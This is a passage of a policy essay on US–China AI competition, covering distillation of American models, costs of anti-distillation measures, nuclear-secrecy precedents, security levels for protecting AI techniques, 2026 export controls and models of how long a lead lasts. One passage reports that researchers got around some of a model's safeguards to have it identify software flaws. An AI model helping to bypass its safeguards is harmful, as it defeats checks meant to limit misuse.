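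CNAS offers indirect evidence that distillation matters a great deal. It quotes a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who said Chinese companies had to stop relying on shortcuts. It also notes that China has fewer companies selling expert-written training data, so its developers may be getting that data from American models. Most generally, it argues that capable companies in a very competitive market would not run such large distillation operations if they didn't benefit from them.

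Companies might run distillation campaigns even for a fairly small gain. Fortune gives the price of Fable as $50 per million tokens of output, so even 400 billion tokens would cost $20 million. Moonshot alone raised $2 billion in May 2026, and a company with that much money could reasonably spend $20 million to save a few weeks. The campaigns show that distillation is worth more than it costs, but not that it saves most of a year.

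Other analysts think Washington exaggerates the role of distillation. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, accepts that distillation helps Chinese models learn to reason, but attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. He also credits Moonshot with developing its own way of coordinating many AI agents. He thinks stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

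The design of Kimi K3 supports him. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the others. In ordinary attention, the number of calculations grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes about 100 times as many. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size instead, so a text ten times as long takes only about ten times as many. LMSYS (2026), whose engineers adapted their software to run K3, found that the model used linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and departed from convention in several other ways. Moonshot could not have copied this design from Claude's answers, because a model's answers do not reveal its architecture.

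K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with about one trillion for its predecessor. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi calls the model "somewhat distilled" but thinks its size explains many of its gains. A developer that needs fewer calculations can train a bigger model on the same chips. Osmonbekov quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, who says Chinese developers have cut the calculations needed for attention by a factor of about ten.

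Distillation could still have contributed a lot, because a developer can design an efficient model and then train it on a rival's worked solutions. Architecture helps explain how Moonshot could afford such a large model, while distillation could explain some of the model's skill at coding, which is what Moonshot allegedly wanted from Claude. This evidence fits a saving of a few months better than one of nine to 12 months, but the estimate is very uncertain.

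Even if 18 months is right, blocking distillation would not produce that lead immediately. Let *g* be the present lead in months and *p* the average pace of Chinese developers without distillation, as a share of the American pace. The lead would reach 18 months after

(18 − *g*) / (1 − *p*) months.

If *g* is 7.5 months, the middle of Chhabra's range, the American lead would take 10.5 months to reach 18 months if Chinese progress stopped completely. It would take 21 months if Chinese developers progressed at half the American pace, and more than four years if they progressed at 80 per cent of it. Models already trained on answers from American models would not get worse, and other Chinese developers could learn from them.

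### What protection costs the seller

The answers most useful to a customer are also the most useful for training a student model, so a seller can't make distillation much harder without making its product worse, harder to get or less private.

OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning since o1, and other developers usually do the same. This makes mistakes harder for customers to find, because they can't follow the steps behind an answer. It also gives only partial protection against copying, since a rival can still train on the final answers, which for a programming task may include thousands of lines of working code.

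Anthropic has tightened its checks on universities, security researchers and start-ups because people had often used programmes for these groups to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest applicants must now prove more before they can start work. Anthropic also loses revenue from a very large market by refusing to sell in China.

Detecting distillation can conflict with customers' privacy. Many businesses use Claude and other models through cloud companies, and Amazon's cloud service promises not to share their questions or the answers with the model's developer. CNAS points out that this promise may prevent developers from noticing distillation. Cloud companies could share more, but that would weaken a guarantee that persuades businesses to trust them with confidential work.

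The American agencies advise developers who suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that the answers are less useful for training. This could also spoil the work of honest customers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every common distillation method also has harmless uses, so a detector is bound to make mistakes. Suppose that 100 of a company's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the other accounts. It would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers. About nine in ten of those receiving worse answers would therefore be honest customers, who might not know that their answers had changed.

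A developer can also limit who gets access to a model, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. A rival is much less likely to collect millions of the model's answers when the seller has few customers and knows them all. But the developer gives up most of the sales while its lead is greatest, and a competitor may release a similar model first. Keeping the model entirely inside the company would prevent rivals from collecting answers as customers, but it would also eliminate all revenue from selling access.

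Several policy researchers doubt that companies can solve the problem themselves. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls industry's defences necessary but insufficient, and Just Security argues for trade restrictions and sanctions on the companies responsible. Fedasiuk would also use sanctions, but only against large-scale fraud. He thinks a ban on distillation itself would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

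### Reactors sold for peaceful purposes

No country sold atomic bombs, but several sold or gave away civil reactors that could make plutonium. President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in December 1953. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, governments released a lot of research on reactors and on extracting plutonium from used fuel.

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor near Bombay, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither agreement required international inspections. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in 1960. Indian engineers then built their own plant to extract plutonium from its fuel. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. It described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion and therefore within its promise.

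Canada and Anthropic both sold something useful on condition that the buyer not use it for a particular purpose, and neither could easily enforce that condition afterwards. The CIRUS reactor gave India a source of plutonium, the material that had held up the Soviet bomb for years, so it mainly shortened the wait for materials (M in the earlier formula). Access to Claude gives a rival training examples but not the chips to use them, so distillation mainly reduces what a follower has to work out for itself (K).

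In response to the Indian test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began meeting in 1975, and agreed to be cautious about selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. In 1978, under American pressure, France backed out of a contract to supply Pakistan with an extraction plant. Pakistan still got the bomb by enriching uranium with centrifuges based on designs A. Q. Khan had stolen, but it did not test a weapon until 1998.

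Selling a reactor without an extraction plant is a little like selling a model's answers without its reasoning. In both cases, the seller provides most of the benefit but withholds the part most useful for a forbidden purpose. Withholding that part works better for reactors because a reactor stays in one place, inspectors can count its fuel rods, and the supplier can require the customer to return the used fuel, as the Soviet Union often did. A customer can copy a model's answers without leaving a trace the seller could inspect, and the seller can't take the answers back.

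Nuclear exporters could sell power reactors without selling weapons, because the two are different products. A leading AI developer sells the same model that its rivals are trying to match, and the only separate civilian version it could offer would be a weaker model.

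## Whether the nuclear precedent supports secrecy in AI

An AI developer that sells access to its best model can still hide how it made the model. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called on American companies to guard their training methods at least as closely as nuclear secrets. His essay series *Situational Awareness* is the best-known attempt to use the history of the atomic bomb to argue for secrecy in AI.

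1. Secrecy, and not only a shortage of fissile material, delayed rival bombs.
2. AI developers could guard their techniques about as well as the United States guarded its nuclear secrets.
3. Guarding the techniques would slow the leader less than it slowed the followers.

Therefore, secrecy can buy AI developers time.

"Time" here means extra months of capability lag. Nuclear history directly supports only the first premise. The other two are about AI companies and could be false even if secrecy had worked perfectly for the bomb.

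### Whether secrecy delayed rival bombs

The hydrogen bomb is the best evidence that secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and France already had fission bombs and experienced designers, yet the Soviet Union spent about four years looking for the idea behind the two-stage design, and France spent about one. The best evidence against this view is the first Soviet atomic bomb, because the Soviet Union had the American design by 1945 but had to wait until 1949 for its plutonium.

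Aschenbrenner relies on a different case. Enrico Fermi kept his graphite measurement secret, and Walther Bothe, working in Germany, got the same measurement wrong. Aschenbrenner writes that Germany turned to heavy water as a result, and that this ultimately doomed its bomb project.

That claim is too strong, because a German project that chose graphite would still have had to build production reactors and a separation plant during the war. But the secret probably made a German bomb less likely, which is enough for the first premise.

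The graphite case also shows that a secret works well when a rival's mistakes are expensive to correct. Bothe's mistake lasted because purer graphite was expensive to make and test. An AI developer that gets a misleading result from a small model can repeat the experiment within days. Mistakes should last longer when a technique helps only very large models, since few developers can afford to repeat those tests. A leading developer's results from its largest training runs may therefore be the closest AI equivalent of Fermi's measurement.

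So the first premise is true of some nuclear secrets and probably false of the most famous one, the design of the plutonium bomb. Secrecy delayed rivals when they had most of what they needed but lacked an idea or a measurement. This supports Aschenbrenner's case, because many AI developers trying to catch up are in that position. But the United States guarded the plutonium bomb's design as closely as anything it had, and Soviet intelligence still obtained it before the first test. AI companies could guard their secrets as closely and still lose them.

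### What better protection would involve

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that leading AI companies protected their techniques no better than an ordinary start-up. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. He thought companies could fix this because only dozens of people at each one needed the key details of any given breakthrough. He also noted that trading firms that use mathematical models kept their secrets, even though people had told him that someone could give away such a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation.

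Limiting how many people know a technique could delay its spread a great deal. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate of staff turnover, that 6 per cent of the people who know a technique join a rival each year. The first of them would leave after about three days on average if 2,000 people know it, and after five months if only 40 do. The comparison with trading firms is less convincing, because a trading firm uses its methods itself, while an AI developer sells a product that rivals can study.

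Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways in which an outsider could obtain a technique without permission. They then defined five security levels, each adding measures to the one below it and meant to stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's approximate resources | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
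| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted devices, sharing research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal group or disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, $1 million; an employee has less money but more access | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Leading state-backed group on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel rules |
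| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The lowest two security levels are ordinary good practice, and many AI developers may already have reached them. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security above level 3 to change how a company works.

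At level 4, a company would do its sensitive work on networks with no outside connection, and nobody could open the most valuable material alone. Staff would leave their phones outside secure research areas and work remotely only from approved places. They would have to report certain relationships, get approval for publications, and take holidays so that a colleague filling in might notice anything suspicious. The company could plant slightly different false details in different documents to trace a leak. It would stop using AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers, although a leading developer could use its own.

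Level 5 would require staff to do all work on the most sensitive techniques at approved sites. The company would buy equipment for different compartments through separate suppliers, so a state that had tampered with one supplier's products could not reach everything. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this rule especially hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. Even with all these measures, they write only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

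RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* suggests that companies might need government help to reach security levels 4 and 5, the highest of its five levels. The measures include vetting staff to government standards and building facilities that may need official approval, which could take years. A company cannot grant its own staff a government security clearance. Aschenbrenner goes further and argues that only a government has the necessary powers, including the power to threaten leakers with prison. The *Atomic Energy Act* of 1946 gave the American government that power over nuclear secrets.

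### Whether researchers would accept it

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the staffing problems that a project with the security of Los Alamos would face today. A standard government background check can take months or years. By one measure, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might never pass. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, said that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

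Sella Nevo, who led RAND's earlier study of how to protect model weights, replied that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Most staff at an AI company can do their jobs without being able to read the full weights of its best model.

Nevo's reply works better for weights than for techniques. A company can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, while its techniques are also in documents, conversations and people's memories. In a later study of techniques, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, conclude that protecting techniques would restrict daily work more widely than protecting weights. A company could still apply strict rules to a few techniques that a small team uses, but not to those that most of its researchers need.

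A government could prevent staff from joining competitors by merging the companies into one national project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine this option for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. They list limited spread of advanced AI as an advantage of a national project, but they also list keeping the American lead as a difficulty and think such a project carries a high risk of war. They consider how developers could secure their techniques an open question.

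### What happened to the forecast of leaks

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs behind far more capable AI to China within 12 to 24 months. He thought the breakthroughs would come from methods such as reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data.

China had one of these methods sooner than he forecast. By January 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot had used reinforcement learning to train rivals to o1. But the public record does not suggest that they learned the method through poor security at OpenAI. DeepSeek had published its own version of the method four months before the forecast, and OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave DeepSeek a reason to go further. Stricter security at OpenAI would not have prevented DeepSeek's earlier work or OpenAI's own announcement.

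It is harder to judge whether Chinese intelligence has stolen other techniques. Aschenbrenner cites the case of Linwei Ding, but that theft came before the forecast and concerned Google's data centres. A successful spy might leave no public trace, so the absence of a known theft is weak evidence that none happened.

The length of the lag does not show whether secrecy would work in AI either. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets and China to stay competitive if they did not. Chinese developers have stayed months behind, which is consistent with leaks but also with Chinese developers mostly reading published research, studying rivals' products and finding techniques for themselves.

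The second premise is therefore most plausible for a technique that few people know and that leaves no sign in the finished model. Better security could keep such a technique from leaking through departing staff and many spies, but it could not have hidden the main idea behind o1, because followers already had most of the pieces.

### Whether secrecy would slow the leader less

Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security would slow research. He argues that American companies would do better to work at 90 per cent of their present speed and keep their advantage than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. If only one company adopted strict security, it could fall behind its American competitors, so he thinks the national interest requires all of them to adopt it.

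His comparison assumes that followers get everything without strict security and nothing with it. Most real cases would be somewhere in between. Let *c* be the share of its speed that the leader loses and *f* the share that the follower loses. If the two had been advancing at the same pace, over a year the lead would grow by

12(*f* − *c*) months

of progress at that pace, or shrink if *c* is larger. The follower's loss depends on how much it was relying on leaks. If *s* is the share of its progress that comes from leaks and *e* is the share of those leaks that security stops, then *f* = *s* × *e*.

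The following numbers are invented. Suppose security costs the leader 10 per cent of its speed and stops half of the leaks.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from leaks (*s*) | Follower's loss of speed (*f*) | Change in the lead over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 20 per cent | 1.2 months longer |
| 20 per cent | 10 per cent | None |
| 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.6 months shorter |

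Nobody has measured *s*, but it is probably higher for American followers than for Chinese ones, because American companies hire so many of one another's staff. Strict internal security would not cut Chinese developers off from their main sources of techniques, such as published research and their own experiments. It might therefore slow American companies more than their Chinese rivals.

The programming contests that Yin and Wang studied are better evidence for the third premise, because secrecy in those contests favoured the record holder. However, rivals can learn more from AI products than from a closed contest.

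Compartmentalization also harmed the Manhattan Project less than it would harm an AI company, because the project already employed most of the people best able to use its secrets. Many of the people who could improve an AI company's techniques work for its competitors.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether the highest levels of security were justified. Both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be very disruptive. They differed on how much the techniques were worth, which is also hard for a company to know in advance.

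A shortage of chips strengthens the third premise, because it slows the experiments a follower must run to rediscover a hidden technique. Secrecy would also disrupt the leader's own work very little if only one small team needed the technique, because everyone else could go on working as before.

Secrecy can therefore delay followers for a limited class of techniques, namely those that only a few people need to know, that the product does not reveal, and that followers would need many expensive experiments to find. The nuclear precedent does not show that closing off AI research as a whole would lengthen the lead, and doing so could shorten it.

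### A lead built on chips

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It describes two possible futures. In one, the American government stops chip smuggling and the use of foreign data centres to get round its controls, tightens restrictions on chipmaking equipment and acts against distillation. American models then have that lead by 2028. In the other, the government does not take these steps and Chinese developers stay a few months behind.

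This plan relies very little on companies keeping their techniques secret. Anthropic argues that developers with more compute can run more experiments and find more techniques, which improve their next models, and those models can then help with further research. On this view, a large advantage in chips eventually becomes an advantage in techniques.

Anthropic goes too far in calling better techniques "not a substitute" for compute, since they helped DeepSeek come close to the leading American models with far less of it. Anthropic could reply that American companies can adopt the techniques DeepSeek publishes and run them on far more chips. That would preserve the American lead, but a follower could still use better techniques to make up for part of its shortage of compute.

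The plan is closer to General Groves's attempt to buy up the world's uranium than to the secrecy around bomb designs. In the earlier formula, chip controls increase both the wait for materials (M) and the time it takes to learn techniques by experiment (K). Controls on distillation also increase K, by denying followers a model's answers rather than the method behind them. Even if Anthropic is right about the size of the possible lead, its argument supports controlling chips and access to models, but only weakly supports hiding research.

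In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes seven of Anthropic's assumptions. One is that the next two years will decide the competition. He points out that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, while in its new paper the company expects AI of this importance in 2028.

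The length of that period matters because chip controls may work less well over time. Ding argues that the controls give China a reason to develop its own advanced chips and to build supply chains that future controls cannot reach. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, those drawbacks could outweigh an early advantage.

Ding also argues that important technologies spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change how armies worked, and Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. For a time, OpenAI's own software team had to spend every Friday cleaning up poor work by its AI agents. He acknowledges that AI could spread faster, particularly if it starts to improve itself.

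These examples show how quickly organisations adopt a technology once it exists, not how long a rival developer needs to learn a technique. A Chinese company could match an American model in four months even if Chinese industry took 20 years to make good use of it. AI's results in mathematics later in 2026 support Anthropic's expectation of rapid progress, but they do not test Ding's claim about adoption.

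Ding's argument about distillation is weaker. He questions Anthropic's claim that Chinese developers depend on it, but mainly by citing a warning that the company's broad language could harm American developers. He also notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated books. Neither point helps show how much Chinese models gain from the answers of American models.

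Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, also doubts that the American lead will last, because it depends mainly on access to compute and China is determined to close that gap. This objection is stronger for the 2030s than for Anthropic's two-year period. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, although China could reduce its chip shortage sooner if Washington allowed more sales.

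Chips could also become less decisive. When Caputo (2025) wrote *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their largest pretraining runs. He argued that if progress came from other methods, such as reasoning, more companies could reach the frontier and controls based on training scale would lose much of their force. Hidden techniques would then matter more, but more rivals would also be looking for them. Scale still seemed to matter in 2026, when Moonshot made Kimi K3 nearly three times as large as its predecessor.

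### How AI moved towards the nuclear pattern in 2026

During 2026 Anthropic did not give ordinary customers access to some of its strongest models, including the internal Claude model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and, at first, Mythos Preview. Rivals could not buy access to either.

Limiting access to Mythos Preview did not give Anthropic a long lead in at least one skill, building complete exploits. GLM-5.3, which could also do this, followed only four months later. The comparison is an imperfect test of limited access, because GLM-5.3 may have been less capable and Anthropic had released a related model to the public in June. Still, followers already knew from Anthropic's announcement that a model could build complete exploits.

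The American government briefly restricted access much more severely. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on computer security. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using either version, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

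The order was an export control. American law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that this could apply to foreign employees who used a restricted model directly or through their company's internal tools. Under the Atomic Energy Act, disclosing information to an unauthorized person inside the United States could similarly be a crime.

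However, the government's immediate concern was misuse, not the theft of Anthropic's methods. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. It later tested several weaker models, including a Chinese one, and reported that they could.

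On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

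Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, and computing power to run its own tests. These promises bring the company closer to the government, but they cover testing and misuse, not the vetting and isolated facilities that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe at levels 4 and 5.

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models and agents. It exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and it does not restrict foreigners' access through websites and apps. Foreign developers could therefore keep learning from Chinese companies through these channels. The draft would matter more if Chinese developers published less, and Anthropic noted in May that they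 seemed to be keeping more of their best models private.

The table compares what a company can achieve by keeping a model internal with what a government can achieve by barring foreign users. The entries are rough judgements.

| Reason lags are short | Keeping the model internal | Barring foreign users |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals train on the model's answers | Prevents it unless someone gains access illegally | Makes it harder, but rivals may use false identities |
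| Rivals see what the model can do | Prevents it if the company announces nothing | Changes little, because permitted users can describe the model |
| Staff move to competitors | Changes little | Changes little, and may encourage foreign staff to leave |
| Rivals read published research | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |
| Rivals find the technique themselves | Removes a clue that the search is worthwhile | Changes little |
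| Rivals have enough chips to test ideas | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |

If a company kept a model internal and never mentioned a breakthrough, it could also keep a kind of secrecy that the United States lost at Hiroshima, because rivals might not know that there was anything to look for. In the earlier formula, this would lengthen the delay before they started (S). But Anthropic and OpenAI have strong reasons to announce what their internal models can do, since impressive results attract customers, investors and staff. Both companies announced their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within two weeks of finding them.

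## How much a few months' lead is worth

Secrecy, chip controls and limits on distillation could each add a few months to a leading developer's lead. Those months are valuable only if the developer or its government can finish something useful in them.

### What leaders want time for

Even a three-month lead can be profitable, because the company with the best model on sale can win customers in that time, though selling access also helps its rivals. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI that can help to develop better AI. In 12 interviews, researchers suggested that companies would keep such models to themselves to avoid helping competitors. In ten, they pointed to the need for revenue and investment as a pressure to release them. One start-up founder said that "holding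 a model back is expensive" for companies that must keep raising money.

Selected defenders had Mythos Preview for about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Defenders can find and fix many flaws in that time, but a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and some are slow to do so.

Estimates of the time needed for safety work differ widely. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting research group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years.

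The present lead is too short for either. Most measured lags are two to ten months, and even the 18-month lead that Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra thinks is possible without distillation would only fall within Amodei's range.

A single company also has less time to pause than its country does. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for six months would probably fall behind an American rival before a Chinese one.

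### Why the same lead can last four months or twelve

Gan's calibration, in which a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, comes from a model in which the follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up a fixed fraction of whatever the leader still knows and it does not. Gan calls the second part diffusion. In symbols,

d*F*/d*t* = *r* + δ(*C* − *F*)

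Here *C* is the leader's capability, *F* is the follower's, *r* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the full model, *r* rises as the follower gets more compute and as its improving models help with research.

Diffusion therefore slows as the gap closes. If *r* stays constant and the leader stops when it is *G* units ahead, the follower draws level after

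(1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*r*) months.

Suppose the follower is six units behind and advances by one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Diffusion therefore closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower is still 1.9 units behind after six months and has slowed to less than half its original speed. It catches up after 12 months.

Gan's main calibration is very similar, with 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress coming from diffusion. Gan calculated this share from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from judgements by the AI Futures Project, so it isn't a measurement of how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. With the simpler formula, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94 per cent if the follower is four months behind and 58 per cent if it is eight months behind.

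Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that a developer must quadruple its compute to double its research speed. The calibration covers a future period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and lasts 18 months at full speed.

The table shows what happens when the follower depends less on the leader. It is six months behind in every row.

| Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's | Share of its initial progress from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader |
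|---|---|---|
| 13 per cent | 81 per cent | 12.0 |
| 27 per cent | 61 per cent | 9.1 |
| 42 per cent | 41 per cent | 7.6 |
| 71 per cent | None | 6.0 |
| 100 per cent (equal compute) | None | 4.4 |

A lead measured in months therefore understates how much room the leader has if the follower mostly copies, and overstates it if the follower does its own research with as much compute as the leader. The follower in the last row catches up in less than six months because its compute has grown since the leader did the same work.

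Real followers probably fall between the extremes. A developer would reach a research speed of 13 per cent with only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. That share may be roughly right for a small Chinese company such as MiniMax, given the spending gap that Epoch AI found. It is much too low for China as a whole, which has about a seventh of America's compute by the Hoover Institution's estimate. If China put all of that compute into one project, Gan's equations imply that it would take about ten months to catch up with a halted leader without any diffusion, and less with some.

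In the example with constant research speed, a leader that halved its pace instead of stopping would never lose its lead, because it would still advance faster than the follower could through its own research. The gap would shrink from six units towards 2.25. At its new pace, the leader would take 4.5 months to cover 2.25 units, so the published lag would fall only from six months to 4.5. But if the leader then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in seven months, compared with 12 if the leader had stopped before slowing down. The published lag, which is the usual measure of a lead, would therefore understate how much the leader had given up.

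### What cutting diffusion would do

In Gan's main calibration, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Gan uses the first change to represent better protection of techniques and the other two to represent chip restrictions, but does not model the costs of these measures.

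In this calibration, a 10 per cent cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 18 days. Protecting techniques becomes more useful than restricting research when the catch-up time is more than twice the lead, because the follower then depends more on what it copies.

Halving diffusion would take much more than better security inside companies. Gan's δ combines every way a follower learns from a leader, and such security affects only some of them. If strict internal secrecy stopped a tenth of that learning, it would add 18 days to the lead. But if it also slowed the leader's research by 10 per cent, the leader would lose more than 18 days of progress in a year.

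### What a month is worth when progress speeds up

A six-month lead means a larger gap in capability when AI is improving quickly. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, six months of progress reduce the loss about as much as three and a half years did before.

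This does not mean that a month's lead is now worth seven times as much, since the earlier rate was low partly because OpenAI was making most of its progress in ways other than lowering pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously.

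The new rate may also be temporarily high. The pseudonymous gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the figures combine ordinary progress with a backlog, and the rate will fall once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests a smaller acceleration. METR's staff studied the company's research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with results from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. They tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests instead that Anthropic may just have got the same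 benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025.

Assuming that the pace has doubled is more cautious than assuming it has risen sevenfold. If it has doubled, a six-month lead now gives as much extra capability as a 12-month lead used to. This strengthens the case for protecting even a short lead, particularly in a skill such as cyberattack, where a slightly better model may find flaws that a weaker one misses.

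But faster progress also means a leader loses more by pausing. If progress doubles in speed, a leader that stops for a month gives up twice as much capability as it would have before, and its rivals gain twice as much if they have sped up too. Inspectors, legislators and builders of secure data centres get no more time from that month than they did before. AI can speed up some safety research, but it doesn't let a government pass a law or negotiate a treaty twice as fast.

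If progress keeps accelerating, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability. At full speed in Gan's model, AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three months to cover the second. A follower that stayed exactly six months behind would trail by about 6 per cent of the scale at the start and 71 per cent at the end. A leader would therefore do best to use its lead for safety work before the fastest stretch, when a pause gives up less progress, unless that work depends on studying the later models.

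Whether such a stretch will come is uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that the current acceleration can continue only if better models keep adding to research effort and that effort keeps producing better models. A shortage of compute for experiments could interrupt this loop. Davidson thinks METR's findings make early automation of AI research much more likely but only moderately raise the chance of runaway progress.

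### How Anthropic is spending its lead

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes principles for American legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside companies. To stop AI from improving itself too quickly, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

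Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these measures. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay in reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

| Measure | Milestone it would delay | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
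| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

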